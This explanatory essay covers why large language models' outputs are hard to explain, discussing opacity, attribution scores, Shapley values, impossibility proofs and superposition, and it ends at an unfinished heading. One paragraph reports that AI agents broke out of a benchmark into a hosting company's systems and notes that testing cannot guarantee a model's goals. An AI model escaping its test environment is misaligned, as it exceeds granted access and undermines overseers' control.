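# Why the outputs of large language models are hard to explain, and how the standard differs from the one set for people

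## What can be seen in a language model and what is not understood

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model produces its output using only arithmetic on a very large collection of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the model can read every one of those numbers and record every intermediate result. But when a model recommends a treatment, declines a request or gets a sum wrong, in most cases nobody, including its developers, can explain in terms a person could follow why it gave that answer and not another.

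This state is usually called *opacity*. People can inspect the model's workings, but those who need to understand them do not. People are opaque too. A doctor cannot list the neural events behind a diagnosis, and patients mostly accept the reasons she gives instead. Whether it is fair to ask more of a machine depends on what exactly is missing in the machine's case, and to judge that, a reader needs to know something about how a language model computes an answer.

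### One token on its way through a transformer

All modern large language models use a design called the *transformer*, which dates from 2017. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe its steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. In their example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291, which are only labels. For each label, the model looks up a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, which can be thought of as encoding what the token might mean.

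The token "bat" has the same starting vector in every sentence, so even in a sentence about a baseball game, that vector carries traces of both the sports equipment and the animal. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, and each block does two things to it.

The *attention* step moves information between positions in the text. For "bat", the model computes a relevance score for each token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from those positions into the vector for "bat" in proportion to the weights. If "baseball" came earlier and gets a large weight, the vector shifts towards sport and may lose its animal component.

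The *feed-forward* step then works on each position separately. It consists of *neurons*, which resemble brain cells only loosely. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and passes on a single number:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the numbers in the vector, the $w$'s and $b$ are constants fixed during training, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result $a$ is the neuron's *activation* on this input. The layer combines the activations of all its neurons into an update to the vector, and the next block repeats the process with its own constants.

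A *parameter*, or weight, is a number set during training that stays the same for every prompt. An *activation* is a value the model computes while processing a particular input, so it changes with the text.

After the last block, a final layer converts the vector at the last position into a score $z$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

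$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. A page-long answer takes hundreds of passes, so no single step determines the whole answer.

### Nobody writes the parameters

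Engineers write the program that carries out these steps, but they do not set the parameters by hand and would not know which values to choose. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes training as a cycle that starts from random parameter values and repeats trillions of times. In each cycle, the model predicts the next word in a passage from an enormous body of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and on human ratings of its outputs. Many recent models are also trained to write out reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. At every stage, people choose the data and the target, and an automatic procedure sets the parameters.

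A language model differs from ordinary software in that its parameters have no recorded purpose. A programmer who adds a line to a payroll system has a purpose in mind, and a colleague can ask about it. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine, compares developing a language model to growing tomatoes, where a gardener can water and weed and get a tomato plant without having any idea how the plant works.

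Keller and Eisenmann write that engineers cannot foresee many of the abilities that appear in a trained language model, even though they understand the hardware down to its logic gates, the code specifies a definite series of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the training objective.

### Kinds of opacity

A system can be opaque for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* divides opacity into three kinds. The first is secrecy, when a company hides how its system works to protect a commercial advantage, stop people gaming the system or keep regulators away. The second is lack of expertise, as when the code is public but the person it affects cannot read code. The third remains even for a skilled reader with full access. Burrell, quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, attributes it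 to a "mismatch between mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and reasoning on a human scale. Training searches for a combination of numbers that lowers the error, and nothing in that search favours a combination that someone could put into words.

Disclosure laws or open-source software can deal with secrecy, and education with lack of expertise, but the mismatch has no remedy as simple. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the list to eight sources, including missing tools and lost knowledge (businesses still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s whose last generation of programmers is retiring). It also distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. In the first, a network has learned a pattern that matches a familiar concept, such as "tree", but holds it in an unfamiliar form, spread over many numbers. A translation exists, and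 researchers can look for it. In the second, the network responds to subtle patterns that match no existing human concept, so someone would have to coin one or settle for an approximation. Researchers disagree about how often a single neuron stands for something a person would recognise.

Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* sets out a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who came to the subject from computer simulations in science. A process is *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. On this account, opacity is a relation between a process and someone trying to understand it, so the same system can be more opaque to a patient than to an engineer. Greif takes "essentially" to mean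 that the person has no realistic way past the limits, not that understanding is logically impossible.

The definition does not settle what counts as a relevant element, as Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through*. If the elements of a simulation are large stretches of computation, there are few of them and a scientist can know their results, so the simulation no longer counts as opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Language models pose the same dilemma. An observer can easily know that the twelfth block has run, or check one multiplication out of billions, but learns almost nothing from either. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits language models better, because researchers already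 have a complete inventory of a model's elements and still struggle to explain its outputs.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. A person can have any one without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the program will not reveal that this happened.

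Machine learning involves two algorithms. Engineers know the one that adjusts the parameters. The other is the procedure the trained network follows to turn an input into an output, and nobody designed it. Creel points out that an observer could trace every neuron's response to an image in a small network and predict the classification, but still not know why the network got it right or how much each neuron contributed. She concludes that such networks lack functional transparency. Large language models have the same problem. Engineers can read the code and record the exact values computed in a run, but neither gives them a description of the learned procedure.

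### What publishing the weights changes

Some developers release a model's parameters for anyone to download, and such a model is called *open-weight*. These releases help distinguish the sources of opacity. Mann and colleagues suggest identifying the source by asking first whether someone is concealing the system, and then whether it is opaque even to the relevant experts. An open-weight model is largely not concealed, though the developer may still keep the training data private. Publishing the weights removes secrecy about them, but the lack of expertise and the mismatch remain. A lay reader who downloads the file is no better off than before. An expert can run the model, log every activation and change any parameter, but still won't find in the file an account of why a given prompt led to a given reply.

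People with a stake in the matter have blurred the difference between what can be seen in a model and what is understood. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, the online companion to a book that warns of human extinction from AI, describes claims made by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm said in a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the internal mechanisms of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. The website has an obvious interest in the story, but Nanda works on the black-box problem himself.

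### The explanation gap

The *explanation gap* is the difference between what a model can do and the part of it that can be explained by mechanisms a person can follow. Its size depends on what counts as an explanation, and someone who asks for an answer to be explained may want any of three things. A *causal explanation* identifies what in the system produced the answer. A *justification* gives reasons that support the answer, whether or not they played a part in producing it. A *prediction of behaviour* states what the system will do when the input changes.

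An invented clinic in Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, shows how these come apart. Staff must decide whether to fast-track patients with chest pain to a cardiologist, and they start with a scoring rule:

$$s = 1.0\,(\text{abnormal ECG}) + 1.0\,(\text{raised troponin}) + 0.5\,(\text{age over 65}) - 1.0\,(\text{clear non-cardiac cause})$$

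Each item counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, and a score of 2 or more means fast-track. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG and a pending test for troponin, a blood protein that signals heart damage, scores 1.5 and waits. The test shows raised troponin, the score goes to 2.5, and the patient is fast-tracked. When the physician asks why, the nurse answers that the ECG was abnormal and the troponin was raised. Her answer gives the cause of the result and a sound medical reason for it, and anyone who has the rule can work out that the patient would have kept waiting if the troponin had been normal.

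Later the clinic adds a chatbot, which recommends fast-tracking a patient and cites the patient's age and ECG. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed from raised to normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards fast-tracking. This may be a good justification, since age and an abnormal ECG are real grounds for concern, but it does not tell the physician what produced the recommendation or how to predict what the chatbot will recommend for the next patient. Pafla and colleagues present the scene as an argument, not an experiment, and they limit their criticism to open-ended chat whose reasons are not tied to a fixed, checkable set of factors.

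The clinic's rule would be just as easy to trace, but much harder to justify, if someone had set the weight for age absurdly high. A model can also predict well without explaining why its predictions hold. Creel mentions Ray Fair's 1978 model of American politics, in which a strong economy returns the party in power. The correlation is fairly robust, but critics declined to call the model a satisfying theory until someone had shown the processes behind it.

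### Is the gap widening, and is "black box" the right name for it?

In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that AI systems are beginning to advance faster than people's understanding of them. They added that AI's understanding of human behaviour is meanwhile expanding, according to Tech Xplore's *Human understanding of AI can’t keep up with its advancement, researchers say* (2026).

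In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) broke out of a benchmark, a standardised test of their abilities, and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) recounts a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany brought up the incident. Shoshany argued that people understand very little of what a network learns, and that testing alone cannot guarantee that it has acquired the goals its developers wanted.

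Henry, who writes on a personal blog and calls himself an armchair researcher, accepts the incident as a real failure but makes a good objection to calling language models black boxes. He argues that the phrase conflates being unable to look inside with not yet fully understanding what one sees. A customer who sends text to a company's server and gets text back cannot look inside, but anyone who holds the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer. Unfinished understanding is ordinary in a young field. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does, and Henry does not think that makes the worm a black box.

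He also points out that researchers can do things to a model that neuroscientists cannot easily do to a brain, such as switching off one component of its internal state and watching what changes. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have copied activations from one prompt into the processing of another, and have used this technique to pinpoint where a model stores certain facts. But the article cautions that when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its function, and that researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing a different place from the one where the concept seemed to be.

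Henry is right to object to the phrase "black box", because it suggests that the problem is access, and for open-weight models it mostly isn't. He agrees with the people he criticises that nobody fully understands these systems, but disagrees with them about how to describe the systems and about the outlook. His example of the worm is also discouraging for anyone who hopes that a complete list of a model's parameters will soon lead to an explanation, since researchers have had a complete diagram of the worm's 302 neurons for some forty years and still have not settled how the animal works.

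## Why a decision cannot be usefully divided among billions of parameters

The most literal way to explain a model's answer would be to state how much each of its parameters contributed. Such a number is an *attribution*, a score for how much one input or internal unit contributed to a given output. The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so secrecy is not an obstacle, but there are three other possible problems. Computing the scores might take too long, there might be too many for anyone to read, or a person might read them all and still not know why the model gave its answer. Computing is the smallest of these problems, and the last is serious even in a network with two neurons.

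### Removing one part at a time

The simplest way to measure a unit's contribution is *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising the unit to see how the output changes. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.90, and setting one weight to zero lowers that probability to 0.88, then by this measure the weight contributed 0.02.

To process one token, a model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ operations, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. (This ignores the cost of comparing tokens with one another in the attention step, which is small for short texts.) A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about $1.4\times10^{10}$ operations per token, and ablating each weight in turn takes 7 billion runs:

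$$7\times10^{9}\ \text{runs}\times 1.4\times10^{10}\ \text{operations per run}\approx 10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

One high-end AI chip, at its peak speed of roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, would take 27 hours to do this for a single token. An answer of 500 tokens would take about a year and a half, or 14 hours on a thousand such chips. This is a lot of computation for one answer, but less than AI companies use to train a model.

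Neurons are much cheaper to test because there are fewer of them. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. One chip could ablate each of them in turn in about 7 seconds. The cost explodes only when someone wants to know what neurons do in combination:

| What is ablated | Number of runs | Time for one token at $10^{15}$ operations a second |
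|---|---|---|
| Each weight of a 7-billion-parameter model | $7\times10^{9}$ | 27 hours |
| Each neuron of Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 7 seconds |
| Every pair of those neurons | $1.05\times10^{11}$ | 19 days |
| Every group of six | $1.3\times10^{31}$ | $6.6\times10^{18}$ years |

The universe is about $1.4\times10^{10}$ years old, so no foreseeable hardware will finish the last row. Combinations matter in real models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing several can disrupt the prediction.

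### Scoring everything in one backward pass

Calculus provides a shortcut for single units. The *gradient* of the output with respect to a number inside the model is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Training already relies on gradients, which developers compute with an algorithm called backpropagation. It works from the output back to the input and gives the gradient for every weight and activation in one pass. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. For the 7-billion-parameter model, both passes together take about $4.2\times10^{10}$ operations, or 42 millionths of a second at the speed assumed above, compared with 27 hours for the ablations.

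To turn a gradient into a score, researchers multiply it by the unit's activation. If a neuron has activation $h$ and the output is $f$, then a straight-line estimate of what the output would lose if $h$ fell to zero is

$$f(h)-f(0)\approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}$$

A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by its gradient, so a neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.02 gets a score of 0.06. A weight's score is its value multiplied by its gradient.

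Shilov and colleagues calculated the absolute value of this score for ten million prompts, using the log probability of the model's most likely next token as the output. The score takes little compute, but it does pick out parts of the model that matter. When they checked it against neurons that other researchers had already tied to arithmetic by a different method, the 40 neurons with the highest average scores on arithmetic prompts included between 61 and 93 per cent of them, depending on the task.

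The gradient estimate can also miss a neuron's effect, because it assumes the output changes linearly, and the network's output may not. Suppose the output is $\min(1,h)$, which rises with $h$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $h=3$ the gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero, yet removing it would take the output from 1 to 0. The score also treats every other unit as fixed, so it misses pairs of neurons that can each compensate for the other's removal. A backward pass can score billions of units individually with little compute, but it does not reduce the number of possible groups.

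### Fifty-six billion bits

Reading a score for each of 7 billion parameters would take 222 years at one score a second. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the parameters themselves. Stored at 8 bits each, 7 billion parameters come to 56 billion bits. A person reading English day and night at the average speed of 238 words a minute would take in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading all 56 billion would take 14 years. Memorising the parameters is even less feasible, since the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

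Researchers routinely have a computer sort the scores and display only the largest, so that nobody has to read them all. Shilov and colleagues, for instance, keep only the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Sorting helps if a few units account for most of the output. But if the thousand highest-scoring weights made up a tenth of the total, the other nine tenths would be spread across billions of scores, each too small to notice, and the short list would show only a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of the computation.

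The entries on the list would also mean nothing to the reader. In the chest-pain scoring rule, the weight of 1.0 belongs to "raised troponin", which a physician understands, but a high-scoring weight in a language model is identified by a position such as block 12, row 3,051, column 977. A neuron's position is no more informative, and many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

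### Could someone write a shorter version?

Perhaps 56 billion bits is just an inefficient format, and a clever enough researcher could write a short text that captured everything the model does. Suzuki and Wang set out to prove that for a good model of a complex task, nobody can. They call an explanation *completely faithful* if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. The file of weights, together with the code that runs it, passes this test, and an ordinary paragraph of reasons fails. With binary coding, their main result reads

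$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+\ell+2\log_2(\ell+1)\ \ge\ C(y\mid x)+c$$

Here $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\ell$ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that prompt. $C(y\mid x)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the answer, the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$. The constant $c$ does not depend on the model or the prompt.

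The argument for such a bound comes from data compression. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can encode an answer in about $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$ bits by giving likely answers short codes. The explanation supplies those probabilities, so the explanation and the code together form a program for the answer, and they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it. If the shortest program takes 10,000 bits and the model predicts well enough for the code to take 4,000, the explanation must be at least about 6,000 bits long. Suzuki and Wang average this over prompts and conclude that when a task is complex and the model performs it well, an explanation cannot be both short and completely faithful.

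Suzuki and Wang use length as a stand-in for interpretability. This is fair because an explanation too long for anyone to finish is useless, however clear its sentences are. A person could follow a long text if it were repetitive, but they reply that any such text has a short equivalent. Their assumption that real tasks are complex enough is harder to check, because no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity. They present the claim that no short program could produce good text as a hypothesis, supported by the failure of text generation before large models.

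The bigger weakness is that the bound is low. A program can always contain the answer and print it, so $C(y\mid x)$ never exceeds the length of the answer by more than a constant. For an answer of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each, the minimum length the inequality sets for an explanation is therefore never much more than 24,000 bits, about a page. The inequality does not establish that a complete account of a language model has to run to billions of bits, though that may well be true. The result also covers only completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and a physician who wants to know whether the troponin result made a difference does not need the probability of every possible reply.

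### Two neurons, one score, several mechanisms

Scores for individual neurons can fail to explain an output even when a network has only two neurons and all the scores are quick to compute and fit on one line. For example, a network might output 1 for "fast-track the patient" and 0 for "wait", with neurons A and B whose activations $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 for a particular patient. In the first version of this network, either neuron is enough, and the output is $\min(1,a+b)$. In the second, both neurons are required, and the output is $\max(0,a+b-1)$. Both versions fast-track this patient.

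In the first version, either neuron alone is enough, so ablating just one leaves the output at 1. Both neurons score 0, which suggests that neither matters, although ablating both takes the output to 0. In the second version, ablating either neuron takes the output to 0, so each scores 1, and their contributions add up to 2 even though the output is only 1.

The *Shapley value* avoids both oddities. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Applied to neurons, it switches them on one after another, records how much each one adds at the moment it joins, and averages over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the output with only the units in set $S$ active, the value for unit $i$ out of $n$ is

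$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

With two neurons there are only two orders. If the network needs only one of them, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of one half. If the network needs both, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, which also averages one half. B gets the same score as A in each case. The scores now add up to the output, as shares should, but they are identical for two opposite mechanisms. A physician who asks what would have happened with A switched off cannot tell from a score of one half whether the decision would have stood, as in the first network, or flipped, as in the second.

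A third network, in which each neuron simply adds half, produces the same Shapley values again:

| Mechanism | Output with both / A only / B only / neither | Single ablation (A, B) | Activation × gradient (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\min(1,a+b)$ | 1 / 1 / 1 / 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both needed: $\max(0,a+b-1)$ | 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
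| Each adds half: $(a+b)/2$ | 1 / ½ / ½ / 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

*Integrated gradients*, another widely used method, does no better here. It raises all the activations together from a starting point to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. In the first network, the gradient for A is 1 until the activations reach one half and 0 after that. In the second, it is 0 until one half and 1 after that, so the average is one half in both networks.

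Single ablations distinguish these three networks from each other, but they cannot distinguish the first from one in which A and B do nothing and a third neuron drives the output. The second column of the table distinguishes those two because it lists the output for every combination. For 20 neurons, that column would have about a million entries. For the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the number of entries would have about 138,000 digits. Computing an exact Shapley value also generally requires every entry, so in practice people estimate it from a sample.

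### Contributed compared with what?

Every score measures the actual output against what the output would have been under some alternative, called the *baseline*, which someone has to choose. Suppose the output is $2h$, where $h$ is a neuron's activation, and $h$ is 3. Against a baseline of zero, the neuron contributed 6. If the baseline is instead the neuron's average activation over many prompts, it contributed nothing if that average is 3, and −2 if it is 4. All three figures are correct for their baselines. Even zero is not a neutral baseline for a neuron whose activation is almost never zero, because setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

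In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how much this choice matters in small image classifiers. They looked for *circuits*, sets of connected units that together produce a particular behaviour, by discarding units one at a time as long as the output stayed close to the original. They held the discarded units at either zero or their average. They then used verification software, which can prove a property for a continuous range of values, to check whether each circuit still matched the full network when the discarded units took other values they could really have. Across four sets of images, 38 to 58 per cent of the circuits found with zeros passed, as did 33 to 63 per cent of those found with averages. The circuits that failed had seemed to work partly because of the baseline used to find them.

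Building the check into the search produced circuits of similar size that always passed, but the search took between 3 and 90 minutes, compared with less than a second on average for the ordinary search. The networks tested were far smaller than any current language model.

### A proof that scores can be no better than guessing

A user might settle for less than a mechanism and ask only which way the output would move if something changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods the scores cannot be relied on even for that. Their "features" are a model's inputs, such as an applicant's income or a pixel in an image. The family consists of methods with two properties that sound like virtues. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output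 over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of input $j$, $x$ is the case the user wants to understand, and $\mu$ is the baseline. A method is *linear* if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

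A hypothetical loan model whose only input is income shows a problem with completeness. The model gives an applicant who earns 50,000 a 60 per cent chance of approval, compared with 0 per cent at the baseline income of zero. Completeness requires the score for income to equal the difference, 0.6. The score is the same whether the chance of approval keeps rising with income or peaks at 80 per cent for an income of 40,000 and is already falling at 50,000. An applicant who knows only the score therefore cannot tell whether earning more would raise or lower the chance of approval.

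The theorem generalises this. A user sees only the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near $x$, say rising or falling. Let *specificity* be the probability that the user correctly recognises a rising model, and *sensitivity* the probability that the user correctly recognises a falling one, both for the least favourable model of each kind. Then, whatever rule the user follows,

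$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who tosses a coin and never looks at the scores gets one half for each, and so already reaches the limit.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The second is that the set of possible models includes some that can vary freely outside that neighbourhood, as in the loan example, because the proof changes a model's behaviour far away to produce any chosen score. Neural networks of moderate size can vary in this way. The scores are reliable for linear models, which cannot.

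The theorem covers every possible model, including awkward ones that training might never produce, but Bilodeau and colleagues have some evidence that the problem also arises in practice. For a simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower an input and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Methods that use only the input's immediate neighbourhood, such as the plain gradient, could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

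None of these experiments involved a language model or scores for internal neurons. The argument still applies if we treat the later layers as the model and the activations they receive as its inputs, but it is not yet known how often trained language models bend in the harmful way. Scoring groups may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for group scores. In the two-neuron networks, a score for the pair would be correct, since A and B together account for the whole output, but it would be the same for all three mechanisms.

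Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. The loan applicant, for example, should ask for the result at 55,000.

### Finding the smallest responsible group

Since scores for single units can mislead, it might be better to look for the smallest set of neurons that produced the answer. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that it is *NP-complete* to find a set of at most $u$ neurons that reproduces the network's output on a given input with everything else removed. Nobody has a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete,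 and finding a small set that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Keeping the network shallow does not make these problems easy in general, and neither do the kinds of approximation the paper considers.

These results describe the worst case for plain feed-forward networks, which are one component of transformers. Engineers solve many NP-complete problems well enough in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that software built for those problems might work for the single-input versions. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

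Adolfi and colleagues also identified an easier task, which is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without, but it may also contain any number of unnecessary ones. A search can find one by putting the neurons in order and repeatedly halving the range that contains a point where removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. For 458,752 neurons, that takes about 19 tests. The researchers suggest that popular search methods sometimes give interesting results because these methods are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that the unnecessary neurons help explain why the results vary so much from task to task.

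An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how the easy request and the hard one can lead to different answers. A network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and combines six components by XOR, an operation that gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The output always equals $x_2$. The first component computes $x_2$, the second and third both compute $x_1$, and the fourth computes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. The first three components together give the right output, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a researcher who tests them one by one will report that all are essential, even though the second and third can be removed together without changing the output.

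The second and fourth components together also produce $x_2$, though neither can alone. The same output therefore has two complete explanations, the first component by itself and the second together with the fourth. These explanations share no component, and neither can be made any smaller. Hadad and colleagues can single out the first because it is smaller, but all six components are running in the intact network.

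### What is impractical about it

It is mostly possible to calculate what each parameter in a language model did, even when there are billions of them. Computing first-order scores for every weight takes about as much computation as two extra runs of the model. Removing each weight in turn takes much more, but is still possible. No hardware can finish the calculation over all combinations of weights, and in the worst case there may be no fast way to find the few combinations that matter.

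Dividing a decision among billions of parameters is impractical mainly because the finished list of scores would not explain the decision. The list's length is a smaller problem, because a computer can shorten it, though the shorter list may leave out most of the computation. Two networks can have the same complete and exact two-entry list even if removing neuron A would reverse the decision in only one of them. Scores are still useful for choosing which parts to test, as the example of the arithmetic neurons suggests. A person with a specific question, such as whether the recommendation would change if the troponin were normal, can usually answer it by changing that fact and running the model again.

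## What a single neuron responds to

A list of the neurons that mattered most to an answer would be far more useful if each neuron could be labeled with the one thing it responds to. If a neuron in block 20 of a language model responded only to mentions of troponin, its score would be as easy to interpret as the troponin weight in the chest-pain rule, and a researcher could describe the model's internal state by listing the labels of its active neurons.

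Early results gave some reason to hope for this. In 2015 and 2016, researchers looked through the neurons of small language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of the current line, although nobody had trained the networks to have such neurons (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

In 2020, a group at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its neurons responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", as quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post that explains this research to lay readers. This neuron became the field's standard example of what can go wrong when interpreting a single neuron. Language models also have neurons like this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken,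 Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website.

Polysemantic neurons like these make it impossible to list every neuron under a single name. When the InceptionV1 neuron is active, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

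### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper that developed the idea, starts from the observation that some neurons match a single concept cleanly, though these seem rare in large language models.

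*God Help Us* gives an example in which two neurons, A and B, represent five concepts. This is possible because each concept has its own combination of activations. The code for "dog" is A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the code for "apple" is A at 1 and B at 0.5. But the codes can become ambiguous when two concepts are active at once. If the code for "heart" is A at 0.5 and B at 0.5, then "dog" and "heart" together put A at 1 and B at 0.5, which is the code for "apple".

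A layer with thousands of neurons has much more room. Each concept corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of activations across the whole layer, which we can picture as an arrow of length 1. If two arrows are exactly perpendicular, the concepts do not disturb each other at all, but a layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ arrows that are all perpendicular to one another. If they only have to be nearly perpendicular, there is room for vastly more. Suppose concept $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $d_i$, and the layer's activations are the sum of all the active concepts. A later part of the network can recover concept $j$ by measuring how far the activations point along $d_j$, which gives

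$$\text{reading}_j = x_j+\sum_{i\neq j}x_i\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The sum on the right is *interference*. The quantity $d_i\cdot d_j$ is 0 for perpendicular arrows and 1 for identical ones. For two randomly chosen arrows, its size is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 neurons. The terms of the sum partly cancel, so if $k$ other concepts are active at full strength, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/n}$.

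Suppose this layer holds 100,000 concepts. If each is active on one token in 5,000, about 20 are active at any time, and the interference is typically about 0.045. A concept's reading should be 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present, so an error of that size does no harm. If each concept is instead active on one token in 40, about 2,500 are active at once and the typical interference rises to 0.5. Roughly 16 per cent of the absent concepts would then have readings above 0.5, producing more than 15,000 false positives per token. Superposition is therefore useful only when concepts are rarely active together. Most concepts in text meet this condition. For example, few sentences mention both troponin and billiards.

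Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret because the packing is arbitrary. A network could arrange 100,000 nearly perpendicular arrows in countless ways that work equally well, so knowing that a neuron responds to cats wouldn't help predict what else it responds to. Many researchers concluded that they had to untangle the network before studying it, usually by training a second model called a sparse autoencoder on its activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this method split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into parts that each came closer to having a single meaning.

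### One model labels another's neurons

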